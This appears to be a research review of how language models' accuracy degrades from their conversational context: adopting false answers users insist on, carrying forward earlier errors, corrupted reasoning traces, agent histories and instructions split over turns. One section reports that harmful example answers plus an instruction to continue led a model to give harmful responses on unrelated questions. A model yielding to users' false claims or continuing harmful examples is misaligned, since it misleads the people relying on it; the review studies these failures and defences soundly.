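A bare objection did almost as much damage as suggesting a wrong answer, but it also led the model to correct 12 of its mistakes. Suggesting an answer mostly moved the model toward that answer, whether it was right or wrong. The ten losses after the correct answer was suggested are probably mostly scoring errors.

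*Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026) tested what happens after a model accepts a false answer. The researchers used questions that a model had answered correctly in two wordings, and had the user insist on a wrong answer for up to four turns. Once the model adopted it, they saved the conversation and continued it in several ways. One small model, Llama 3.2 3B, adopted the false answer on 95.8% of the questions and usually failed to return to the right one in the same conversation. Another, R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, adopted it on 92.5% but answered correctly in all 62 cases when asked again.

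For Llama, the conversation itself caused much of the persistence of false answers. In a controlled repeat with 46 of these answers, the model gave the right answer 16 times with the full history in its context, and 42 times when the researchers replaced the history with the original question and a neutral acknowledgment. Six larger models, including GPT-OSS 120B and Gemma 4 31B, adopted 87 false answers between them. They returned to the right answer in 79 cases with the history and in 75 in a new conversation, so there was no sign that the history kept them from correcting their errors.

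Taking back a false claim often fails to undo its effect in smaller models. In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) tested seven open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on two sets of 500 questions, for 14 combinations of model and question set. A user argued for a wrong answer over several turns and then withdrew the claim. The table counts the combinations in which each remedy restored the model's normal behavior, judged by a strict standard for both accuracy and the probabilities of the answer options.

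| Remedy | Combinations restored, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Retraction, system instruction or self-check, with the history kept | 2–3 |
| Neutral summary of the conversation | 11 |
| Reconstruction of the facts of the task | 12 |
| Deletion of the history | 14 |

On MMLU-Pro, after an instruction to ignore the user's claims, Qwen2.5-14B still gave the wrong answer a probability 27 points higher than in a clean conversation. Adding trusted evidence raised average accuracy from 36.8% to 92.9%, even with the conversation history left in place.

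A new conversation helps only if the error came from the old one. Tran tested ways to fix the 81 answers that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong without any suggestion and got wrong again when asked a second time. Asking once more fixed one, and starting a new conversation fixed none. Letting the model abstain also fixed none, and the model abstained on 62% of the questions it had answered correctly. Supplying the correct answer fixed 75 to 95%, depending on the wording. In four models, including Qwen2.5-32B, adding a retrieved sentence that contained the answer fixed 67 to 76% of such errors, while adding one without the answer fixed 2 to 12%. Sentences without the answer also did harm, as only 30 to 78% of previously right answers stayed right.

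Clearing the history also removes valid corrections. Dutta and colleagues tested a rule on two small models. Whenever a model reversed its answer, the software asked the question in two new conversations and accepted the result only if both agreed. The rule reduced persistent false answers from 2 in 200 to none. But in a separate test in which the user's corrections were valid, right answers fell from 163 in 200 to zero.

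### Whether a falsehood spreads to other questions

All these follow-up tests concern the same fact as the suggestion. To find out whether accepting one falsehood impairs a model's reasoning more widely, a tester would have to get the model to accept it and then ask about something unrelated. A limited search found no experiment that does this.

*Beyond Belief* (2026) describes a test of whether a false claim affects a model's answer to a related question. The model first rates how far it trusts the claim. A second message then asks for practical help in a situation where the claim applies, such as one where acting on it would mean paying a fee or missing a deadline. The test can catch a model that rates a claim as untrustworthy but still relies on it. The same design could measure effects on unrelated reasoning if the second message asked an unrelated question. It would also need a comparison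 with a true claim of similar length, because almost any added text changes some answers.

Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) came close to such a test in *Reading Too Much into Context*, but their passages were unrelated to the question, not false. They asked five open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, to accept or reject nine false claims about wind energy. Some prompts began with a passage about everyday activities. These passages made all five models more likely to accept the false claims. Averaged over the models, acceptance rose for all nine claims, by about 4 to 27 points.

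The effect was general across these claims, but the reason is uncertain. The same passages raised acceptance of these claims by 14.2 points more than acceptance of matching true statements, which the researchers take as evidence against a uniform lean toward "Accept". But the models already accepted about 89% of the true statements, and a lean strong enough to raise acceptance from 50% to 65% would raise it from 89% only to 94%. A uniform lean could therefore explain part of the difference. Because harmless passages had this effect, a similar rise after a planted falsehood would not show that the falsehood itself had spread.

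Newer models also respond to whether a passage is broadly positive or negative. Zheng and colleagues had eight models choose between a more and a less cautious action in everyday work decisions where either choice was defensible. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the less cautious action 41% of the time without added text, 1% of the time after accounts of defects, delays or shortages, and 83% of the time after accounts of things going well, although the facts of the decision were the same. GPT-5.6 Sol also almost never chose the less cautious action after the negative accounts. A false report of a failure could therefore influence a model's later decisions, though a true report might do so just as much.

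## Earlier mistakes left in the context

Suppose a model keeps a running total over a long task, writes 57 when the total should be 67, and must then add 12. If it writes 69, it has carried the old error forward but added correctly. If it writes 71, it has made a new error. Only new errors on later steps would be a sign of self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier mistakes make further ones more likely.

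### A running sum with a rewritten history

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested for this effect in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task made of very easy steps. Each run begins with a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. In the simplest version, the model receives one word per turn, looks up its number, adds it to the running total and replies with the new total. The dictionary contains all the knowledge the task requires, and the given words determine which numbers to add, so the model doesn't have to plan.

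The researchers ran this task on Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which answered without reasoning first. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half its runs.

A result like this can occur without any impairment. If a model has the same chance p of getting each step right, its chance of completing H steps without an error is p to the power H. That chance falls to s after

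H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. A model that is right 99% of the time reaches a 50% chance of at least one error after 69 steps, and one that is right 95.5% of the time reaches it after 15. The researchers therefore also measured turn accuracy, which counts a turn as right if the model changed the previous total by the correct amount, even if that total was wrong. Turn accuracy ignores errors that the model only carries forward. It fell too as the runs went on.

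As such a run continues, the context gets longer and contains more mistakes. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format and chose what share of them would be wrong. When none are wrong, any difference in accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100 must come from length. If accuracy at turn 100 falls further as the share of wrong answers rises, the mistakes are responsible, because the number of turns hasn't changed.

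With an error-free history, the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, and adding errors to it lowered their accuracy further. The larger models Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but they still got steadily worse as the share of errors rose.

A wrong total at turn 40 gives no false clue about the number to add at turn 100, so the damage reached separate steps. That fits a general impairment, at least within this task. But the results are averages over 100 runs, or 20 to 50 for the largest models, so they don't show whether all the runs became slightly worse or some collapsed. Every step was also of the same kind, so we can't tell whether wrong sums would make the model worse at a question about history.

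The researchers think this happens because a language model learns in training to continue a text in the most likely way, and after many wrong totals, another wrong total is likely. The same tendency lets a model pick up a new task from a few correct examples. This would explain why larger models, which are better at learning from examples, are no less affected by bad ones.

Turning on the Qwen3 models' reasoning mode, so that they reasoned before each answer, removed the effect. At turn 100, they were as accurate when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. Their reasoning traces did not refer back to the earlier answers, so the models may have avoided the errors rather than resisted their influence. Gemma3 models prompted to think step by step still became less accurate when the history contained worked steps with errors. Having models check their previous total at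 every turn also helped little. Gemma3 models did better at first but ran out of context sooner, and the Qwen3 reasoning models made mistakes in the checks.

Gemma3 12B did improve when the software kept only the most recent turns in the context. But this shortens the context as well as removing errors, so it doesn't show whether the length or the errors had done the harm. It also works only for tasks like this one, where the last total contains everything the model needs.

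### Copies of the same mistake

Language models are often reported to get "stuck" on their own errors. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put a wrong answer into the conversation as the model's own earlier reply and then asked the same question again. Mistakes in the context lowered the performance of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 38% on spatial mathematics problems and by 40% on programming problems. In small models, performance fell by at least another 14% as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five.

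When the context contained an earlier wrong answer to the same question, models often repeated it. This is closer to the effect of suggesting a wrong answer than to a general impairment. Models also copied correct answers. After seeing one valid solution to a programming problem, they tended to reproduce it and explored fewer alternatives.

Very small models may even repeat an action because they have just seen it fail. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports this for agents that call software tools. A second failure of the same call raised the log-probability of trying it again by a further 3.3, which multiplies the probability by about 28. Error messages that quoted the failed call strengthened this effect, because the call then appeared in the context twice. Similarly, *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that small programming models did better when they started over than when they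 saw their own failed program. Asking a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reflect on the failure first still left it 6.1 points behind a fresh attempt.

Removing all of a model's earlier replies helps on some tasks and hurts on others. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), three models attempted the final turn of 48 tasks with and without their previous replies in the context. In 34 cases a model succeeded only without them, and in 5 cases only with them. Keeping the replies caused a large net loss (McNemar's statistic is about 21.6), but the comparison removed right and wrong replies alike, so it doesn't show whether errors caused the loss.

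### A counter that loses its place

A running sum requires looking up a number, adding it and keeping track of the total. When Sinha and colleagues tested lookup and addition separately, models remained almost perfect over long runs. When models received the numbers directly and only had to keep track of the total, accuracy slowly declined. Keeping track of the total therefore seems to be the least reliable of the three operations, although the experiments with rewritten histories did not score them separately.

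*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, October 2026), a study of added text, scored work on the current message separately from work that depends on earlier steps. Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, kept a ledger for 400 steps. Each message contained a code, two whole numbers and a random string. The model had to start its reply with a counter that rose by one at every step, then give the code in capitals, the sum of the two numbers and a copy of the string. If the code had appeared before, the model had to mark it as a duplicate instead. The code and the sum require only the current message, so Serval calls this part local processing. The counter requires the model's previous line, and recognizing a duplicate may require a code from hundreds of steps earlier.

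In some runs, a block of irrelevant prose and invented codes came before each new record. It added about 800 tokens to a prompt that was about 5,900 tokens long at step 100. The table compares 20 runs with the block to 20 without it.

| | Without block | With block |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a counter error | 0 | 20 |
| Lines with a wrong counter | 0% | 63% |
| First counter errors per 100 steps | 0 | 0.71 |
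| Local processing errors per 100 steps | 0.77 | 0.58 |

The block did not clearly worsen the sums and codes, which the same model wrote on the same lines as the counter. A general impairment should have affected them too. A second machine gave the same result for the counter, and its local error rate with the block was 0.96 times the rate without it. The uncertainty on that figure allows an increase of about 60%, but the counter went from no errors in 8,000 steps to an error in every run. The damage was therefore mainly to the value that the model has to carry from line to line, though a test that scored only whole lines would have made it look like a general collapse.

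The model miscounted less often than the 63% implies, because one miscount makes every later line wrong until the model corrects it. New miscounts were about as rare as mistakes in the sums. The block's effect on the counter stands out because the counter had been perfect without the block and because counting errors persist.

In another experiment in the study, Serval changed one line in the model's history so that the counter was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the counter was still exactly 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. The model had carried the error forward and kept adding one correctly, so by the measure that Sinha and colleagues use, it had made no new mistakes. This shows that a wrong value can persist without any self-conditioning. It doesn't contradict the result of Sinha and colleagues, who filled a much larger share of the history with errors and used a harder task than adding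 one.

When an exact reminder of the count came before every message, the model returned to the right value within two steps. The reminder also prevented failures when the context contained the irrelevant block. Over 200 steps, the counter failed in 15 of 20 runs with the block alone, in 19 with the block and a neutral text as long as the reminder, and in none with the block and the reminder. A single reminder after the first error was unreliable. It could be tested in 15 runs, of which 8 stayed correct for at least five steps, and 4 of those 8 later went wrong again.

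Errors in recognizing duplicates rose late in the runs even without a block, from 0.19 to 1.1 per 100 steps. Duplicates of codes from 5 or 40 steps earlier were no harder to recognize late in the run (the model missed 7 of 120 before step 200 and 4 of 100 after). The late errors were false alarms and missed duplicates from 150 or 300 steps back, most of which could occur only late in the run. Comparing early and late accuracy without accounting for this change in the questions would have suggested that the whole skill was impaired.

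These results come from one small model family on one artificial task. Without any block, the counter still failed in 14 of 20 runs of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 2 of 20 runs of the 32-billion-parameter version.

### Errors placed in the reasoning itself

The reasoning trace is another record of a model's own earlier work, and a mistake in it can affect the answer directly. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models the first few lines of a solution to a grade-school arithmetic problem and had them finish it. They compared correct lines with five kinds of corrupted ones, on 100 problems per kind:

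- A wrong calculation replaces a correct result, as in 42 + 14 = 54.
- A changed unit turns, for example, 240 minutes into 14,400 seconds.
- A false opinion follows a correct equation, such as "The problem author thinks 40+5=4".
- Skipped steps leave a gap before the words "Therefore, the answer is".
- Extra steps add true or invented details that the solution doesn't need.

The next table gives the average loss of accuracy in percentage points. The five small models have roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the other eight include GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2.

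| Corruption | Five small models | Other eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 40.6 | 3.9 |
| Changed unit | 15.4 | 4.4 |
| False opinion | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Skipped steps | 5.6 | 0.1 |
| Extra steps | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The two most harmful kinds put a number into the solution that leads to a wrong final answer if the model continues from it. GPT-4o-mini correctly halved the false total of 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. If corrupted text disturbed reasoning in general, the extra steps and false opinions should have done more damage than they did. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from models carrying errors forward. A model can avoid this only by rechecking earlier lines, as Gemini 3 Flash did when it called a planted error a typo and recalculated.

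Part of the loss from changed units may not come from reasoning errors. GPT-4o-mini answered one problem with 9,600 seconds, and the test marked it wrong even though it equals the expected 160 minutes. Some of the other questions didn't specify a unit.

A corrupted line can also disturb a step that it doesn't mention. Given the false opinion that 40 + 5 = 4, Ministral 8B treated the daily increase in squats as growing each day and answered 60 instead of 45, without using the false equation. The researchers attribute most of the loss from false opinions to this kind of reinterpretation. The effect is small, though, and almost absent in the larger models.

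#### Recovery in models trained to reason

Models trained to reason at length recover from most such errors, at least on problems they can normally solve. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open models on problems the models had solved correctly. They cut each model's reasoning trace at five points, altered the text there in one of seven ways and had the same model continue eight times. They counted a model as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer. By this standard, most models were close to perfect in mathematics, science and logic. Early alterations did more harm than late ones, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst.

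Recovery usually made the rest of the trace longer. The table gives the average percentage change in length for three of the models on mathematics problems.

| Alteration | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct step by another model | +14 | +1 | +8 |
| Wrong reasoning step | +32 | +10 | +16 |
| False mathematical fact | +66 | +15 | +18 |
| Random characters | +111 | +6 | +6 |
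| Start of an unrelated trace | +146 | +22 | +35 |
| Paragraph from Wikipedia | +665 | +54 | +167 |
| Paraphrase of the trace so far | −37 | −62 | −44 |

A wrong step led to much less extra reasoning than an irrelevant paragraph did. Another model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote about five times as much after every kind of alteration, even a correct step, so its figures probably measure something other than recovery.

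The paraphrase was the most harmful alteration on average, although it kept the content and added no errors. In the original traces, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt about the reasoning so far, with phrases such as "wait" or "let me check". The paraphrased text had only half as many of these sentences, and the models continued in the same confident style. They checked less, stopped sooner and were wrong more often. After most other alterations, expressions of doubt rose sharply and returned to normal within about five sentences. The models seem to have continued the style of the preceding text, much as the models in the running-sum task continued a series of errors.

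Repeated errors had little effect on the strongest models. QwQ-32B and EXAONE-Deep-32B still reached more than 99% accuracy when the researchers inserted up to five wrong steps, with reasoning in between. Robustness also depended much more on which model continued a trace than on which model had begun it. QwQ-32B was robust on 97% of problems when it continued altered traces from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, while the small model was robust on only 67% with traces from QwQ-32B.

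These tests probably overstate how well reasoning protects a model. The researchers kept only problems that all the models had solved, which removed many of the borderline problems where answers change most easily. Because five right answers in eight met the standard, the tests also missed any fall from eight to five. Reasoning also doesn't improve recovery on every kind of task. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), reasoning models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary ones on tests that reward step-by-step computation, but less often on LogiQA2, a test of logical reading.

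### Mistakes with lasting effects

Agents often make changes outside the conversation, so removing a mistake from their history doesn't undo it. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, saved 319 moments at which an agent had entered a wrong value in a planning grid. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then took over from each of these moments with four versions of the history:

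| History that the new agent received | Next entries right at the end |
|---|---|
| Original | 50% |
| Altered to show that the agent had entered the right value | 44% |
| Original plus a neutral note | 51% |
| Original plus a note naming the error and the right value | 66% |

In the running-sum task, the total exists only in the conversation, so an error-free history also corrects the total. In this experiment, the grid still contained the wrong value. The altered history hid this from the new agent, while the truthful note gave it a reason to return to the entry. In 272 of the 319 cases, the score included the wrong entry itself, so the result mostly reflects whether the agent repaired the original mistake and is weaker evidence about separate steps.

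In a second test, where the agents worked with everyday applications, the effect of a clean record also depended on whether the record was accurate. When a database change had not taken place, the success rate was 28% for agents shown a message that it had succeeded and 45% for agents shown a failure message. When the change had taken place, the rate was 49% with the success message and 38% with the failure message.

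It is hard to tell how many agent failures come from self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% of those in GAIA, 33% in WebShop and 48% in ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. But an agent may repeat a bad search because it has no better idea, and the annotations can't rule this out. Past errors may even help if the agent has recovered from them. According to *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had recovered from one error later recovered from 76.0% of errors of the same type and 47.5% of errors of other types. But some types of error may be easier to recover from, which would produce the same difference.

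### Bad examples as behavior to continue

If self-conditioning comes from continuing a pattern, its strength should depend on whether the context presents the bad material as a pattern to continue. The best evidence on this concerns conduct rather than reasoning accuracy. It comes from work on emergent misalignment, in which bad behavior spreads from a narrow subject to unrelated ones. For example, a model trained to give reckless financial advice may start to give harmful answers about friendship. Bad examples in the context can cause the same spread without any training.

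In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (August 2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro sets of eight harmful answers about finance or extreme sports. They presented the same answers either as examples of how an assistant had responded to earlier questions or as excerpts from documents to consult. The model then answered 64 other questions, and a second model judged whether each response was harmful. The rate of harmful responses was higher with the examples than with the documents, by 30.0 percentage points for finance and 31.6 points for sports. With the documents, the rate stayed below 1%.

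Some of the 64 questions touched on money or physical risk, so the researchers repeated the analysis with the 35 that did not. The rates of harmful responses were almost the same as on the full set, at 28.6% against 1.1% for finance and 31.4% against 1.4% for sports. Harmful responses became more frequent on most of the 35 questions, 21 after the finance examples and 22 after the sports examples.

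The researchers next varied the content and the instruction separately. This table shows the share of harmful responses to the 35 questions:

| Content of the documents | Instruction | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | None to continue | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| Harmful | Continue in the same manner | 54.3% | 54.3% |
| Safe | None to continue | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Safe | Continue in the same manner | 0.0% | 0.0% |

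So neither harmful content nor the instruction was enough alone. Even when the harmful answers appeared as the assistant's own earlier replies, at most 4.8% of responses were harmful without an instruction to continue. With the instruction, Gemini followed the examples whether they appeared as its own replies or as tool output. Grok 4.1 followed them in up to 35.2% of responses when they appeared as its own replies, but in less than 2% when they came from a tool.

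The effect also depends heavily on the model. Liu and colleagues found no effect in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5. In Gemini, which did show the effect, a system message that marked the examples as untrusted evidence reduced harmful responses from 40–56% to zero.

A reckless answer can be well reasoned, so neither these results nor the lower scores on NoisyBench's tests of values show that bad context makes a model reason worse. The results with bad examples do make it more plausible that self-conditioning is a form of pattern continuation. In the running-sum task, the model is never told to continue its errors, but it has to give another answer of the same kind in the same format every turn, which may have a similar effect. If so, the same wrong totals should do less harm when the prompt presents them as a log from another program, and models that ignore harmful examples may also be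 less affected by their own mistakes. Neither study tested these predictions.

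## Instructions spread over a conversation

A model's early replies in a conversation can be wrong simply because the user has not yet mentioned everything that matters. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse models do when users give an instruction bit by bit. They split complete instructions from existing tests into pieces. In one arithmetic problem, from the paper's first posted version (Laban and Hayashi, 2025), Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. The split version opens with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and gives the rest over four more messages, with the melting last. A model that answers after the fourth message will say 3 hours, but the melting makes the correct answer 5 hours.

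GPT-4o-mini played the user, revealing at most one piece of the instruction per turn and rewording it to fit the conversation. The researchers did not tell the tested model that more information would follow. The model could answer at any turn, and its best answer counted, so it had more chances than with a complete instruction. The researchers tested 15 models from 2024 and 2025 on six tasks, with 90 to 120 instructions per task and ten runs per instruction in each condition, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations.

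To check whether splitting an instruction lost information or made the wording harder to follow, the researchers also gave the models all the pieces at once, as a list in a single message. On average, the models kept 95.1% of their original score with the list, but only 61% when the pieces came one at a time. The table gives GPT-4.1's scores out of 100.

| Task | Complete instruction | Pieces in one message | Pieces over several turns |
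|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calls to software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Descriptions of tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Arithmetic problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Every model lost accuracy on every task. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost 36% and 39%, about as much as the others.

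The two models tested on a seventh task, translation, showed no such loss. Each message added two more sentences to translate, and the model could leave its earlier translation unchanged. Rodionov and colleagues found that unrelated earlier turns can also lower accuracy, but the much larger losses here seem to occur only when each message changes the whole answer.

### Aptitude and unreliability

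Laban and colleagues describe the ten runs on an instruction with three numbers. The first is the average score. Aptitude is the 90th percentile, roughly the score of the best runs. Unreliability is the gap between the 90th and the 10th percentile. Here is an invented example for one instruction:

| Instruction given | Scores in ten runs, sorted | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
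| All at once | 60, 60, 65, 65, 70, 70, 75, 75, 80, 80 | 70 | 80 | 20 |
| In pieces | 25, 25, 30, 35, 40, 45, 45, 45, 70, 70 | 43 | 70 | 45 |

The average falls by 39%, mostly because the weaker runs get much worse. The real results were similar. Averaged over the 15 models, aptitude fell from 76.2 to 64.5 points (about 15%), while unreliability rose from 23.5 to 49.9 points (112%). The 10th percentile fell from about 53 to 15. Two pieces were enough to cause this. On 31 longer instructions, GPT-4o's 10th percentile fell from 81 to 38 when the user split each instruction in two.

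When GPT-4o received complete instructions, lowering its temperature to 0 reduced its unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 points. In conversations, where a small difference in an early reply can change everything that follows, unreliability fell only from 41.0 to 29.7, even with the simulated user also at temperature 0.

Since aptitude fell so little, a model can usually still give a good answer, and a second attempt may well produce one. This is evidence against one kind of item-specific failure, in which splitting an instruction makes the model fail it every time. If a model always solved nine instructions out of ten, and splitting them made it fail three of the nine every time, its average and aptitude would both fall from 90 to 60, and its unreliability would stay at zero.

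The two measures are crude, however, on the four tasks where an answer is either right or wrong. With ten runs, aptitude is 100 whenever at least two runs succeed, and unreliability is 100 whenever at least two succeed and at least two fail. An instruction that drops from ten successes to eight therefore gets the same two scores as one that drops from ten to two. A uniform drop in the chance of success would also look like a loss of reliability. If that chance fell from 95% to 60% on every instruction, expected aptitude would stay close to 100, but expected unreliability would rise from about 12 to about 96.

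An average unreliability of 50 could also mean that results vary moderately on every instruction, or that they vary completely on half of them and not at all on the rest. The per-item changes described earlier could show whether the same instructions fail in different models, and ten runs per instruction would be enough for a rough comparison.

### Answers given too early

Laban and colleagues think the models answer before they have the facts, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then build on that answer when they should replace it. On the Python and arithmetic tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the model gave its first full answer in the first fifth of the conversation's turns, and 64.4 when it did so in the last fifth. Correct programs were also 27% longer after a conversation than after a complete instruction, which suggests that leftovers from earlier attempts remain in the final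 answer. These are correlations, and a model may wait longer to answer on instructions that it would have handled better anyway.

Changing the earlier replies is a more direct test. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, took 2,973 finished conversations from five models, replaced every reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose only from 55.0 to 57.7, although splitting the instructions had cost these models about 19 points. On the tasks with right or wrong answers, many results changed in both directions:

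| | Right after replacement | Wrong after replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the model's own replies | 1,134 | 195 |
| Wrong with the model's own replies | 303 | 292 |

Removing the replies raised scores by 22.3 points on calls to software tools but lowered them by 13.3 points on Python functions, perhaps because an early draft of a program contains useful work. To account for answers that would have changed on a rerun anyway, the researchers took 40 conversations in which Qwen3-14B had done badly and had it rewrite the final answer both with its earlier replies replaced and with them left in place. Replacing them improved the score by 36 points more than leaving them in place. So early replies can do great harm in conversations that go wrong, but they account for only part of the loss across all conversations.

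The harm seldom came from one decisive reply. In 237 conversations selected because they had gone badly, Li and colleagues replaced one reply at a time and let the model regenerate the later ones. On average, 31.5% of the replacements in a conversation improved the result, 10.8% made it worse, and the rest had no effect. The replaced reply's distance from the end of the conversation hardly mattered.

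Like the wrong replies that Nam and colleagues planted, these early answers resemble a suggested wrong answer more than self-conditioning.

### Restating the instruction

Laban and colleagues tried two ways of reminding the model what the user had asked for. In one, every new message repeated all the earlier pieces. In the other, a last message told the model that its answers so far were wrong and listed all the pieces again. The table gives average scores on the four tasks with right or wrong answers.

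| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Pieces over several turns | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Every message repeats the earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| Last message repeats all the pieces | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Both reminders helped, but starting a new conversation with the full list helped far more. GPT-4o scored 14 points lower when the list came at the end of the old conversation than when it opened a new one, even though it had already had several chances to answer. The earlier conversation must have caused this difference, unless the remark that its answers were wrong did. Telling GPT-4o beforehand that the user might leave things out, and that it could ask for clarification, raised its score only from 59.1 to 60.2.

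The researchers recommend that users ask the model to collect everything they have told it, then take the result to a new conversation.

### The intent-mismatch reply

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, February 2026) argues that models fail here because they misread what the user wants, while their ability to do the task is unaffected. A model trained to be helpful responds to an incomplete request by guessing what a typical user would mean. If the guess is wrong, the simulated user doesn't object but adds another fact, and the model may treat this as approval.

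Liu and colleagues split the chance of a response into two factors and add up their product over all the intentions the user might have:

P(response | conversation) = Σ P(response | intent) × P(intent | conversation).

Suppose a model solves a task 90% of the time when it has understood it, but understands it in only 60% of conversations. If misunderstandings always lead to wrong answers, it will be right 54% of the time. On this account, spreading instructions over a conversation makes the model less likely to understand the task but hardly affects how often it solves a task it has understood.

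To test the idea, the researchers added a mediator, a language model that rewrites the conversation as one complete request for the tested model to answer. The mediator follows rules that another model derived from a few failed conversations and the complete instructions that had worked for the same tasks.

| Model | Complete instruction | Pieces over several turns | Request rewritten by the mediator |
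|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

The paper reports an average of 92.7 for GPT-5.2 with complete instructions, but the four task scores average 91.1. The mediator recovered about 60% of the loss in each model. With GPT-4o-mini, an ordinary summary of the conversation raised the score only to 54.7, and a memory tool that retrieves facts about the user raised it to 56.5. Liu and colleagues conclude that forgetting is not the main problem.

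The mediator's success fits both explanations, though. One of its rules is to collect facts only from the user's messages and ignore the model's replies, so it removes the early wrong answers as well as clarifying the request. The experiment with the repeated list separates the two explanations better. The last message stated every requirement, which left little to misread, yet GPT-4o still did worse than in a new conversation, so misread intent is unlikely to be the whole cause.

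Liu and colleagues also argue that neither larger models nor better training alone can close the gap, because the conversation lacks the necessary information. That is true of the early turns, but by the last turn of these tests the user has revealed everything. Liu and colleagues also cite a nearly constant loss of about 60% across the models that Laban and colleagues tested, but those models kept about 60% of their score rather than losing it.

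Training has in fact closed most of the gap in small models. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on arithmetic problems in two stages. A model first learned to wait or ask when facts were missing. It then learned to give the same final answer after a conversation as it would give to the full list in one message. Afterwards, the models reached 92 to 100% of their original accuracy with the list. For Llama-3.1-8B, which solved 71.5% of the problems with the list, accuracy in conversations changed as follows:

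| Training | Accuracy in conversations |
|---|---|
| None | 44.7% |
| First stage | 55.6% |
| Both stages | 71.7% |

Learning to wait thus recovered about two fifths of the loss. That figure may understate the harm from answering early, because the first stage also made models wait when they already had all the facts.

### Newer models

The loss has shrunk somewhat in newer models. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that Laban's team had repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average drop of 33%. In the tests Li and colleagues published in September, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points and Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, while the older GPT-4o lost 19.3.

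The improvement is very uneven. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 414 tasks adapted from the same benchmark and scored only the final reply. Average accuracy fell from 91.7% with complete instructions to 55.4% when the instructions were spread over a conversation. The table shows the change, in percent, for three recent models.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
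|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96 → 93 | 97 → 88 | 98 → 95 |
| Database queries | 94 → 43 | 94 → 42 | 93 → 36 |
| Calls to software tools | 87 → 41 | 95 → 51 | 94 → 38 |
| Arithmetic problems | 95 → 77 | 95 → 65 | 98 → 56 |

A single shift common to all tasks can't produce these results, because GPT-5.6 Luna's log-odds of success fell by about 0.6 on Python functions and 3.1 on database queries. On the database task, five of the eight models solved either 45 or 46 of the 107 queries in conversation. These similar totals may mean that the models failed on the same queries, perhaps because of how the test splits them, but models can also reach the same total by failing on different queries.

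The simulated users in the original study did not change their minds, as real users do. Chen and colleagues had the user propose a change, such as buying two bags instead of four, and then reject it. The task stayed the same, but average accuracy in conversations fell by a further 8.1 points. Two neutral clarifications in the same place lowered it by 4.4 points, so the extra turns alone caused part of the drop.

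A rejected change lowered accuracy from 91.7% to 84.2% even when a single message contained the complete instruction. The model had no earlier reply to build on, and the user had stated the decision outright. Here the rejected proposal seems to act as a distractor, with the model treating it as a current requirement because the text mentions it.
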